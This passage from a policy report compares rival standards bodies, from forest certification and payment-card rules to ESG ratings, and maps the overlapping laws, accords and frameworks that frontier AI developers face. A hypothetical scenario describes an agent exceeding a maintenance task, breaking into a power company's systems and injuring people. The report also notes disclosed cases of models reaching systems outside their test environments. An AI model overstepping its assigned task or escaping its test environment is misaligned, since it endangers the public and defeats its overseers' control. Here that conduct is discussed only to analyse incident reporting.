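Better information for buyers would solve this problem, but not the one in the last row. There, much of the harm that the strict label prevents would fall on people who neither make nor buy the product, such as the neighbours of a factory. Buyers care less about that harm, so they value the strict label at only 4.5, and the firm chooses the lenient label even though everyone knows exactly what it means. Society as a whole would gain from the strict label if it spared outsiders over 0.5 more harm than the lenient one, but those outsiders take no part in the sale. If the strict label were the only one, the firm would still adopt it, for a gain of 0.5.

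A lenient label can also do some good. A firm with old equipment might have to spend 7 to meet the strict standard, so it would adopt no standard if that were the only one. It gains 1 by adopting a lenient label instead, and its customers get some protection.

### Lerner and Tirole's model of forum shopping

The informed buyers in the example know what each label means. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) examines how such buyers affect a company's choice of standards body. In the model, a sponsor, usually a company that owns a technology and wants others to adopt it, chooses a body to review its proposal. The body decides whether to endorse the proposal, and users then decide whether to adopt it. A tougher body is less likely to endorse the proposal, but its endorsement persuades more users.

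Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, set out the model in symbols. The users' benefit from a proposal is

U = a + b + c

Here a is the quality that everyone can see and b is the hidden quality that only the body discovers. The last term, c, is a concession to users, such as a cheaper patent licence. The body cares about users, but it also gives a weight α to the sponsor's profit, π. It endorses the proposal if

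U + απ ≥ 0

A body with α = 0 considers only the users. The higher α is, the more willing the body is to endorse something that hurts users but makes money for the sponsor.

Users cannot see b, but they know how friendly the body is to sponsors. They adopt a proposal only if they expect the proposals such a body endorses to benefit them on average. The sponsor therefore looks for the friendliest body that users will still believe. *Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) similarly finds that a body's endorsement is useful only if the body gives enough weight to users' interests.

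For example, suppose b is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10, the sponsor offers no concession, and a is −3. If the body endorses every proposal with a b of at least −4, the average b among endorsed proposals is 3, which exactly offsets the visible weakness, so users adopt. The sponsor has a 70% chance of an endorsement, because 14 of the 20 points in the range are above −4. A body friendlier to the sponsor would endorse more often, but users would ignore its endorsements.

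Suppose the proposal is visibly worse and a is −6. The average b must then be 6, so the body has to reject any proposal with b below 2, and the sponsor's chance of approval falls to 40%. If the sponsor added a concession worth 1 to users, the average b would only have to be 5. The body could then accept any proposal with b above 0, and the sponsor's chance would rise to 50%. The concession is worth making if it costs the sponsor less than a fifth of its profit.

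In this model, sponsors of weak proposals choose tough bodies and make large concessions, while sponsors of strong proposals can choose friendly bodies, so choosing a friendly body is not always a bad sign. Lerner and Tirole conclude that regulation cannot improve on the sponsor's free choice when a proposal is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation makes matters worse when the proposal is attractive.

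Chiao and colleagues compared these predictions with the rules of nearly 60 standards bodies. Bodies that leaned towards sponsors asked them for fewer concessions, and this link was closer in fields with many bodies, where sponsors had more choice. Mature technologies, which the researchers expected to be stronger, tended to go to bodies that leaned towards sponsors. These results fit the model, but they come from technical standards, and the concessions were mostly about patents, so they don't show whether free choice leaves people safer.

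The model also understates the possible harm from forum shopping in two ways. First, it assumes users know how tough each body is, which can be hard to find out. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, point out that certifiers may keep failed applications secret, partly because applicants fear the stigma. Sellers rejected by a strict certifier move to a more lenient one, and a buyer who sees the lenient label may not know whether the seller tried elsewhere first. Second, the basic model counts only the interests of users and the sponsor. It leaves out harm to third parties, such as people living next to a factory, which is the harm that most often justifies a safety standard.

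### Why rivalry may help

If there is only one standards body, nobody can avoid its mistakes. In the Allied Tube case, a respected rival code would have given Carlon's tubing a second chance at approval after the packed meeting. A body without competitors also has less reason to work quickly or answer its critics.

Competition between standards is most useful when nobody yet knows what a good standard would require. Different bodies can try different tests, and people can drop those that work badly. If everyone agreed on one test at the start, they might choose a poor one and find it hard to replace. But people learn very little from trying different tests unless someone compares the results, and the standards bodies may not want to be compared.

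A strict standard can also put pressure on a weak one. Critics of an industry's code often have to argue that something better is possible, and the industry can reply that the critics don't understand the business. That reply is much less convincing once some firms are profitably following a stricter standard written by another body.

### The Forest Stewardship Council and its rivals

Forest certification is the best-studied case of this pressure. Governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the Rio summit in 1992, and the following year environmental groups, timber traders and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). Its members vote in environmental, social and economic chambers, each with a third of the votes, so companies cannot outvote everyone else. Inspectors check forests against FSC's standard, and wood from those that pass can carry its label.

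Many forest companies and landowners disliked having outsiders write their rules. The American Forest & Paper Association started its own programme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), in the mid-1990s and required its members to take part. At first SFI relied mainly on companies to report on themselves, as Responsible Care did. European forest owners launched another rival in 1999, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). PEFC recognises national schemes and later accepted SFI as one of them.

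Campaigners put pressure on the big retailers instead of waiting for shoppers to learn the difference. In 1999, after protests at its shops, Home Depot, the largest American home-improvement chain, promised to favour certified wood. This meant that a few well-informed purchasing departments could make comparisons that millions of customers would never have made.

*Governing Through Markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) compares how FSC forest certification fared in British Columbia, the United States, Britain, Germany and Sweden. Forest companies were more willing to support FSC where they depended on exports to customers who cared about certification. FSC also gained support more easily where a few large companies, rather than thousands of small owners, owned or managed much of the forest, and where the public was already unhappy with forest management. In Sweden, the large exporters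 backed FSC, while many small owners left the negotiations and turned to the rival PEFC scheme.

The book also describes how the industry programmes became more like FSC, while FSC made itself easier to join, for instance by allowing its label on products containing some uncertified wood. Competition therefore weakened the strict standard a little as well as strengthening the weak ones.

Overdevest's *Comparing forest certification schemes* (2010) makes the strongest case that competition strengthened standards more than it weakened them. Campaigners, buyers and researchers repeatedly published comparisons of the programmes, with FSC as the benchmark, and the industry programmes responded by fixing the weaknesses these exposed. SFI brought in outside auditors, moved its standard to a board separate from the trade association, gave environmental groups and other outsiders a role, and added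 a product label. Overdevest calls this "ratcheting" because each comparison raised expectations for the next version.

These were real improvements, but many of them concerned procedure, and a programme can hire outside auditors without requiring much more of logging companies. SFI, for example, has limited clear-cuts to an average of 120 acres, which is still a large area to fell at once. Greater similarity between the written standards also doesn't prove that the forests are in better condition. The industry programmes would probably have improved much less if campaigners had not threatened retailers' reputations, so competition between standards explains only part of the improvement.

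Comparing forest certification programmes was a large job. *Assessing forest certification schemes*, a practical guide, notes that their growing number had set off an intense international debate about which ones were acceptable. It has separate checklists for the standard, the certification process, the accreditation of certifiers and the claims on the label. *Forest Certification as Environmental Law Making by Global Civil Society* (Meidinger, 2002) explains that these programmes both write rules and verify that forest managers meet them. The separate checks are necessary because a strict rule achieves little if the inspector is careless.

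Once the programmes looked more alike, the industry asked buyers to treat them as equals. For years the US Green Building Council, whose ratings many architects and developers use, gave credit only for FSC wood. In 2016 it also began accepting wood from other programmes under a pilot scheme. Accepting several labels is easier for builders, but it moves the market towards the third row of the table, where strict and lenient labels earn the same price. A buyer who recognises a rival programme therefore needs to be fairly sure that it is equivalent, and to keep checking afterwards.

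### How the card brands merged their security rules

The payment card companies had competing security standards for a few years and then merged them. In the early 2000s, each company had its own rules for shops and other businesses that handled card numbers. SC Media's *Visa and MasterCard act to align data protection* reported that the Visa and MasterCard programmes were similar and shared a goal, but used different documents, definitions and standards.

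A shop that accepted both kinds of card had to satisfy both companies, so it could not choose the easier programme. The first premise of the argument against rivalry was therefore false, and the main problem with having more than one programme was duplicated work. Russo (2009), then general manager of the body that now looks after the standard, told Congress in *Do the Payment Card Industry Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* that merchants had complained about securing data in ways that some card brands did not recognise.

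In December 2004 Visa and MasterCard told their members about a single Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. MasterCard's John Verdeschi called security a "noncompetitive issue" and said one approach would benefit everyone. The standard had 12 requirements, including firewalls, encryption and strong passwords. Merchants with more than six million transactions a year needed an annual independent audit and a quarterly network scan, according to eWeek's *New Credit Security Standards Prompt Soul-Searching* (2005).

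The deadline for compliance was 30 June 2005, just after news broke of a large theft of card numbers from CardSystems Solutions, a payment processor. The decision to merge the rules had come months earlier, but the theft made the standard harder to ignore. In September 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa founded a permanent council to maintain the standard. The council also approves the assessors who check merchants, so all five brands accept the same ones (PCI Security Standards Council, *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security*, 2006).

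Merging the programmes was relatively easy here because only five companies had to agree, their programmes were already similar, and none of them won many customers by having its own. The merchants who had to comply also wanted a single standard. The companies could then impose it through their contracts.

Each card brand still ran its own compliance programme and could add its own conditions. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the consulting firm Gartner, said that the council was needed but that the five brands would have to enforce the standard differently, according to ATM Marketplace's *PCI security council draws fire* (2006). A merchant could therefore have to show each of the five brands separately that it had followed the same security rules.

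The merger also left merchants without an alternative standard. According to the PCI Security Standards Council, the founding brands share its ownership and governance equally. By 2009 more than 500 other organisations could comment on drafts, and the council had a 21-member board of advisors, two-thirds of it elected, that included companies such as Wal-Mart and British Airways. But the advisors could not overrule the brands, so the council was still an industry club that mostly wrote rules for other firms.

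Russo told Congress that the brands had never found a company that suffered a data breach while fully complying with the standard. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the standard is so detailed that investigators who search a company after a breach can usually find a requirement the company missed. And with no rival standard in use, nobody could check whether a different one would have worked better.

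### Why ratings of the same company disagree

To learn how companies treat the environment, their workers and their shareholders, investors often buy environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings. Several agencies sell them, each with its own method. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) measured how much six of these agencies disagreed about the same 924 companies in 2014.

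A correlation of 1 would mean that two agencies' scores moved together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they had no such relationship. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings from different agencies. The agencies disagreed most about governance, where the average correlation was only 0.30. According to the journal's summary of *Aggregate Confusion*, the ratings were rarely complete opposites but differed enough to make it hard to tell the leaders from average companies.

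To find out why, the researchers sorted 709 of the agencies' indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much each category counted in each rating. They then divided the disagreement into three parts:

- Scope accounted for 38%. One agency might count a company's lobbying, for example, while another ignores it.
- Measurement accounted for 56%. Two agencies might both rate how a company treats its workers, but one looks at how many leave and the other at how many court cases they bring.
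- Weight, meaning how much each category counts, accounted for only 6%.

The results were similar for 2017. With a different statistical method, scope mattered about as much as measurement, so the exact split is uncertain, but weight mattered little with either method. Agencies that gave a company a good score in one category also tended to give it good scores in others. This may be because analysts specialise in particular companies, and their general opinion of a company affects every score they give it.

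Forum shopping cannot explain this disagreement, because investors pay for these ratings and the companies don't choose who rates them. Rival bodies can evidently confuse buyers even when nobody is trying to lower the standard. Berg and colleagues argue that the confusion also weakens companies' reasons to improve, since a change that raises a company's score at one agency may not raise it at another. They did not measure that effect, but it is plausible, because few managers would spend millions on a change when they couldn't predict whether investors would notice it.

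The study also suggests that rival bodies would need to agree on how to measure things, since they could adopt the same topics and weights and still reach different answers. Berg (2025), in a short summary also titled *Aggregate Confusion*, favours standardising what companies disclose but warns that regulating how agencies interpret it may hinder innovation. This distinction is sensible because investors can reasonably disagree about whether pollution matters more than pay, but should be able to rely on the same figure for a factory's emissions.

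### How sustainability reporting came together

The companies' own reports had a similar problem. By 2020 a large company could choose among standards or frameworks from the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, the International Integrated Reporting Council, the Climate Disclosure Standards Board and others, most of them voluntary. It could use the one that suited it or report selectively under several, so investors struggled to compare it with its competitors.

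Some of these bodies had different aims, so their standards overlapped but could not fully replace each other. GRI mainly asked how a company affects people and the environment, while the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board asked which social and environmental issues could affect the company's finances. An oil company's spill matters under both approaches, but a harm that never costs the company money might appear only under GRI's.

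Large investors wanted figures they could compare, and some asked companies to use particular standards. In September 2020 five of the bodies promised to work together. Securities regulators, who can make a reporting standard compulsory, probably applied the decisive pressure. Their international organisation, IOSCO, called for a common global baseline and worked with the IFRS Foundation, which already housed the International Accounting Standards Board. A voluntary body that stayed out of this effort risked becoming irrelevant once regulators chose a different standard.

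The foundation announced the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) at the Glasgow climate summit in November 2021. By August 2022 the foundation had absorbed the Climate Disclosure Standards Board and the organisation formed when the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board and the International Integrated Reporting Council merged. The ISSB issued its first two standards in June 2023, and IOSCO endorsed them the next month. By mid-2025 about three dozen jurisdictions had adopted its standards or were taking steps to do so.

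The merger was incomplete. GRI stayed independent, and the European Union wrote its own standards, which cover both effects on the company and the company's effects on others. The ISSB writes for investors, so people who live near a polluting factory have good reason to want the GRI or EU standards to continue. A single standard would have been simpler, but it might have left out companies' effects on others, which matter most to those people.

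A common reporting standard gives the rating agencies better data, which could reduce their disagreement over measurement, but their ratings can still differ because each agency chooses what to count. Similarly, the card companies merged their rules but went on enforcing them separately.

### When rivalry harms and when it helps

Competition between standards does the most harm when firms can choose their standard and the people who suffer from a bad choice have no say in it. This is true of pollution and of some of the dangers that the overlapping rules for frontier AI are meant to address. Clearer labels will not be enough in such cases, because buyers have too little reason to pay for other people's safety. Someone has to set a minimum for every firm, usually through a law or a contract that firms cannot avoid. Standards bodies can then compete to offer standards stricter than that minimum.

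Good comparisons of the standards may be enough if buyers themselves would suffer the harm. Buyers need to see what each standard requires, how inspectors check it and, ideally, which firms failed. They also need to be few enough or organised enough to act on what they learn, as the timber retailers were. Without such buyers, FSC could easily have remained a small label for conscientious customers while most of the industry used its own label.

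Rivalry is also more useful early, while people are still learning what to measure. The forest programmes had years to copy each other's better ideas, and the card brands merged their rules when those were already much alike. An early merger would save firms some duplicated work, but it could entrench a bad test before anyone had tried another. While they compete, rival bodies can still agree on common definitions and publish comparable results, which would provide evidence about which approach works.

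Competing standards can merge later only if someone has the power to make them merge. The card brands could impose a single standard through their contracts, and the sustainability bodies faced regulators who could choose a standard without them. Forest certification had strong buyers but no one who could insist on a single programme, and FSC and PEFC are still rivals after more than 25 years.

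## The overlapping standards that frontier AI developers face

A frontier AI developer faces several laws, a political accord, private certification schemes and its own published safety framework. Many of these cover the same matters, and nobody can merge them the way the payment card brands merged their security rules. A developer usually can't choose which laws apply to it, but the laws leave it many choices about what to test and which results count as dangerous.

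### How many AI standards exist

The AI Standards Hub is a British partnership that helps people find and use standards. Its *Standards Database* covered more than 500 standards in May 2026, up from about 300 listed by the Hub in mid-2024. ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, runs the larger *AI Standards Exchange Database* with ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. That database had more than 700 entries when it opened in July 2025, according to Price (2025), in *Research Tools*. By June 2026, it had more than 870.

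ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* explains that ITU built its database in partnership with the Hub, so adding the two totals would count many standards twice. ITU's database includes over 100 standards from the engineers' association IEEE (IEEE, 2025).

Both databases include unfinished drafts, and ITU's also includes technical reports. The Hub's total also includes what the OECD calls "AI-enabling" standards, which cover related subjects such as cybersecurity and software engineering. Recent entries include a draft on how smart cities can respond to public health emergencies and a document about communication networks on building sites. Some of the growth may also come from better cataloguing.

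The totals show that standards bodies are working on many AI standards, but not how many of those standards compete. For example, a guide to AI in medical laboratories doesn't compete with a guide to explaining a model's outputs. The databases also leave out laws and companies' safety frameworks, which affect frontier developers more than most of the entries do.

Counts of AI legislation are also a weak measure of the overlapping standards that frontier developers face, because only a few state laws deal with the training and release of frontier models. A technology trade group counted 1,134 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

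### How three developers treat cyber capability

Companies' safety frameworks have a similar outline but can differ a lot on the same danger. The table compares how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind treated a model's ability to carry out or assist cyber attacks in the frameworks they had in force in autumn 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | No formal threshold; cyber is a capability to investigate | "High" if the model can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets; "Critical" if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale |
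| Test | Specialised tests before or after release, with advice from cyber experts | Automated tests, with deeper expert testing where needed | Early-warning tests, with an alert level set below the threshold |
| Response | Consider restricting access or releasing the model in phases | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development as well | A written case that the safeguards are adequate before general release, and better protection against theft of the model |

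OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could make three different decisions about the same model, even if each followed its own framework exactly. Suppose a model can break into a typical mid-sized company without human help. OpenAI's framework would probably class it as High, so OpenAI would need safeguards before releasing it. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much extra harm the model could cause, and might reasonably decide that it was below the threshold. Anthropic would have to investigate but has not committed to a particular response.

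Companies revise these documents often, and cyber thresholds are likely to change as models improve. OpenAI's 2025 version also let the company adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even so, one company's weak framework could give another a reason to relax its own.

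### Safety frameworks and international risk standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of these three companies and of Microsoft and Meta with international risk management standards, including ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI.

The two kinds of document set out broadly the same process. An organisation decides who is responsible, identifies and analyses its risks, decides which are too high, and reduces them. Under both, it should also update the process.

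The standards and developers' safety frameworks differ most in what they measure. The standards define risk by how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. Safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, and often don't explain how a test result translates into severity or likelihood. This makes it hard to tell whether one company's cyber threshold allows more risk than another's.

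The standards are also stricter about management. They make top managers accountable for risk, and require a separate body to oversee them and enough staff and money for the work. Most of the frameworks are vague about resources or don't mention them. Companies divide responsibility differently. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive make the main decisions, while OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee.

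The frameworks suit frontier models better than the general risk standards do. They name particular dangers, specify when to run tests, and sometimes provide for outside testing and incident reports, which the general standards rarely cover. They are also easier to update. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the International Electrotechnical Commission can wait up to 12 years between reviews.

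Ziosi and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two. Several of them work for organisations that write or promote standards, so they may be inclined to favour standards as a solution. But the gaps they found in the frameworks are specific and easy to check. A company could fill many of them without waiting for a new international standard, for example by explaining its thresholds.

### The laws in Europe, California and New York

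*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) shows that laws are converging on the use of safety frameworks. Under the EU's Code of Practice, which most leading developers have signed, a developer's framework must set risk tiers based on what its models can do. At least one tier must be above the level of current models, and the developer must estimate when its models might pass the highest tier. The Code names four main dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

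California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover the first three of these dangers, but the law has no equivalent of the Code's manipulation category. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and implement a framework.

These laws make a company's promises enforceable. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own framework mainly risked embarrassment. Now California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer still writes the framework, including the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous. It can also change the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

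The laws also cover different companies. The EU presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and the main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A mid-sized developer could therefore have extensive duties in Europe and few or none in California.

SB 53 does not require an outside audit. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed a public registry in which AI auditors would have to enrol before carrying out audits that state law requires, and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. Such a registry could help expose bad auditors, but it wouldn't specify what auditors should check.

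### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers: internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.

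The accord is voluntary, and its four layers do not include reporting incidents to the government. It also does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Instead, the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports that, according to the text, it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law eventually.

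Meta and xAI signed this document, although Meta had refused to sign the EU Code and xAI had accepted only one chapter of it. Their decision is understandable because each company can decide for itself what counts as a "robust" control and choose the auditor who checks it.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes this flexibility and thinks letting developers choose their auditors avoids the problems of government licensing. It suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that publicly makes these promises and breaks them. But it criticises the accord for not specifying who decides whether controls are robust, what penalties the government could impose, or what happens if a new developer refuses to join. Smaller companies had no part in writing rules that courts might later treat as the industry's normal standard of care.

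### Private certification schemes

The Appia Foundation is trying to build a layer between international standards and the people who check whether a system meets them. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects, launched it in June 2026. The first members included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic or Meta. They also included testing firms, an insurer and industrial companies such as Siemens.

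Appia is writing free specifications that turn general requirements into criteria an assessor can check. It also wants companies to reuse one another's evidence. For example, if a developer has shown that its model meets some of the criteria, a hospital software company that builds on the model could rely on that result and test only its own part. This would save a lot of repeated work, but an error in the developer's evidence would pass to every company that relied on it.

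The Appia Foundation says its work complements existing standards, though it expects some of its specifications to become standards themselves. It also says that meeting them does not prove that a company complies with the law. The members write the specifications, and a planned advisory board for academics, governments and civil society does not yet exist. Appia is therefore an industry group, although its members include buyers of AI as well as developers. Some members also sell assessments, so they have an interest in how much testing the specifications require.

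The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks using other software. The standard has more than 50 controls and draws on existing frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001. According to the audit firm Schellman, its six subjects are security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. Certified companies can display a mark in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance.

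To certify an agent, the start-up first helps the client fix any gaps, then tests the agent against hostile scenarios, including attempts to make it leak data. Schellman, which does no consulting, then carries out a separate audit. The tests are repeated every quarter and the audit every year, which is more frequent than most certification. But the start-up wrote the standard, helps clients meet it and runs the tests, so it has a commercial reason to let them pass. An insurer that has to pay for failures has a reason to be strict, as the fire insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories did, but only about harms its policies cover.

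### One model and one incident

Suppose a large American developer releases a model in Europe, California and New York in January 2027. It has signed the EU Code and the White House accord. In March, a customer assigns a routine maintenance job to an agent built on the model. The agent goes far beyond its instructions, breaks into the systems of a power company that operates on both continents, and permanently damages equipment. Several people are injured, and patients in hospitals that lost power are in immediate danger.

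| Instrument | What the developer reports | To whom | How fast | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the Code | The serious incident, its likely cause and the response | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The Commission, which can evaluate the model and impose fines |
| California's SB 53 | The critical safety incident | A suitable public authority if lives are in immediate danger; the state's Office of Emergency Services | 24 hours for immediate danger; otherwise 15 days | The attorney general can seek penalties |
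| New York's RAISE Act | The safety incident | The state | 72 hours | State officials; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| White House accord | Problems with the company's controls | The company's own board committee | No deadline | An auditor the company chooses |
| Developer's safety framework | Whatever the framework promises | Usually managers and the board | Depends on the company | Mainly the company |
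| Appia specifications | Nothing yet, as members are still drafting them | Nobody | No deadline | Nobody yet |
| AIUC-1, if the agent is certified | Evidence for tests and audits | The certifier and the auditor | Quarterly tests and a yearly audit | The certifier and the auditor |

If the developer learns of the incident at 9 a.m. on Monday, California's law requires it to alert a suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. It must also alert the EU by Wednesday and New York by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The full report to California is due just over two weeks after the developer learns of the incident. Under the EU Code, the developer must also send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

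If the power company stops the agent before it damages anything or hurts anyone, the developer might still have to report a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code within five days. It may have nothing to report to California, because SB 53 covers loss of control mainly when it causes death or injury. The accord's controls should prevent this kind of break-in, but under the accord a company could learn of one without telling any government.

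This gap matters because near misses are usually more common than disasters, and regulators can learn from them before anyone is hurt. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed cases in which models reached systems outside their test environments. Several rules cover the worst incidents, but some near misses may go unreported.

### Where the rules duplicate, complement or conflict

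While dealing with an emergency, a developer has to send three governments incident reports that mostly duplicate each other. But the requirements are compatible, and the authorities can do different things with the information, such as warning hospitals or investigating the model. A shared form would remove much of the extra work without weakening any of the laws.

The required safety frameworks also overlap, and a developer could cover most of the requirements in one document. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a Preparedness Framework, which guides the company's internal practice, and a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which applies relevant parts of the first to specific legal duties. Two documents may be easier for regulators to use, but the one OpenAI must follow by law could omit some of its stricter internal promises.

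The accord complements SB 53 by adding an outside audit and a board committee. AIUC-1 also complements the laws, because it covers agents in use while they concentrate on models. Private certificates could start competing, as the timber labels did, if customers accept any of them as proof of safety.

None of these rules forbids something that another requires, but such conflicts do occur elsewhere in technology law. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group that counted the state bills, pointed to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect or keep to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

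A developer that operates in all three places can't follow New York's deadline instead of California's, so it largely can't choose which of these laws to obey. It could avoid a law by staying out of that market, but giving up Europe or California would be very expensive. It is much freer to choose its own thresholds, tests and auditors. The choice of auditor is the most worrying, because a company that pays its auditor and can replace it has the same power that bond issuers had over credit-rating agencies. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state legislator, told the same panel that his colleagues were considering how to prevent such conflicts of interest.

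### Whether variety is useful while measurement is immature

Some people welcome different rules because nobody yet knows how best to measure AI's dangers. Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. Ziosi and colleagues regard differences between companies' practices as normal in a new field.

It is hard to measure how AI systems behave. At a panel in February 2026, Rebecca Weiss, who runs MLCommons, said that uncertainty about their behavior was a barrier to adoption. According to Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), the speakers also repeatedly asked what result is "good enough". Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind pointed out that regulators had already referred to standards that did not exist. If a standards body rushed to fill that gap with one compulsory cyber test, developers might train their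 models to pass it while the real danger went unmeasured.

But the results can be hard to compare, as the ESG ratings were. Two developers may report different scores because one gave its model better tools or more attempts. A country also needs to collect reports of incidents before it can learn from them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment relied on public information, so it may have missed confidential arrangements. The report calls for comparable safety tests and coordinated reporting.

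Cost is another objection. Participants in a discussion summarised in ITU's 2025 governance report wanted to limit the growth of monitoring and reporting requirements. Schruers argued that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses. This argument applies more to general AI laws than to SB 53, which exempts smaller developers from its main duties.

The case for variety is strongest for tests and thresholds, where experts still disagree. It is weak for incident forms, definitions and basic facts about how a test was run, because regulators gain little from receiving the same facts in three formats. OpenAI, for example, has proposed that outside evaluators disclose which system they tested, what tools it had, how they drew out its abilities, what resources they used and how they checked the results. Developers could agree to publish all of this and still use different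 tests.

At the February panel, Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, said he expects standards for the process of managing risk to last, while particular evaluations will need updating as models improve. The Forum has begun some of this more technical work itself, including a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards.

### Attempts to map and merge the rules

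The easiest way to reduce duplication is to map one set of rules onto another, so that a company can see which evidence satisfies both. Appia's specifications partly attempt this. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission are also drafting ISO/IEC 42007, a guide to designing schemes that assess AI systems. OIML's *International Standards on AI* lists 3 November 2026 as the deadline for comments from national standards bodies. The guide could make certificates easier to compare, but it wouldn't force anyone to accept them. The standards authority that three developers are planning would have to fit in with this work or repeat some of it.

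Merging American laws would take an act of Congress, because federal law can override state law (preemption) but a president can't repeal it by order. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no power to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

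The main bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original text would have barred states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This would have produced a single set of rules but stopped states from fixing weaknesses in the federal ones.

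In November, after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her proposal would also expand incident reporting, but that Obernolte had not yet agreed to it. The state governors' association, by contrast, wants the federal government to handle national and international risks and states to regulate how people use AI in areas the states already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

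A federal minimum would stop developers from benefiting from the weakest state law, but officials or courts would have to decide which laws are stricter. That can be difficult even for a simple duty. Suppose federal law required developers to report every serious incident within 72 hours. California's law would be stricter when lives were in immediate danger, with a 24-hour deadline, but more lenient in other cases, with a 15-day deadline. A court could compare the laws as a whole or keep only the 24-hour rule, and developers' duties would depend on its choice.

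At the panel that Keith reported on in December 2026, none of the three speakers was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

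## The Frontier Model Forum as an industry-led standards body

While Congress debates minimum federal standards, the largest AI developers have been writing shared texts, much of the time through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 26 July 2023. Because its members are AI companies, the Forum can draw on knowledge that few outside committees have, but the companies it might constrain also decide what it publishes.

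### Members and scope

One of the Forum's four original goals was to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer, according to a copy of the founding announcement on Longterm Wiki. The Forum no longer lists it. Its three current mandates are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. It concentrates on severe dangers, such as chemical, biological and nuclear threats and advanced cyber attacks, and largely leaves subjects like bias in hiring to other bodies.

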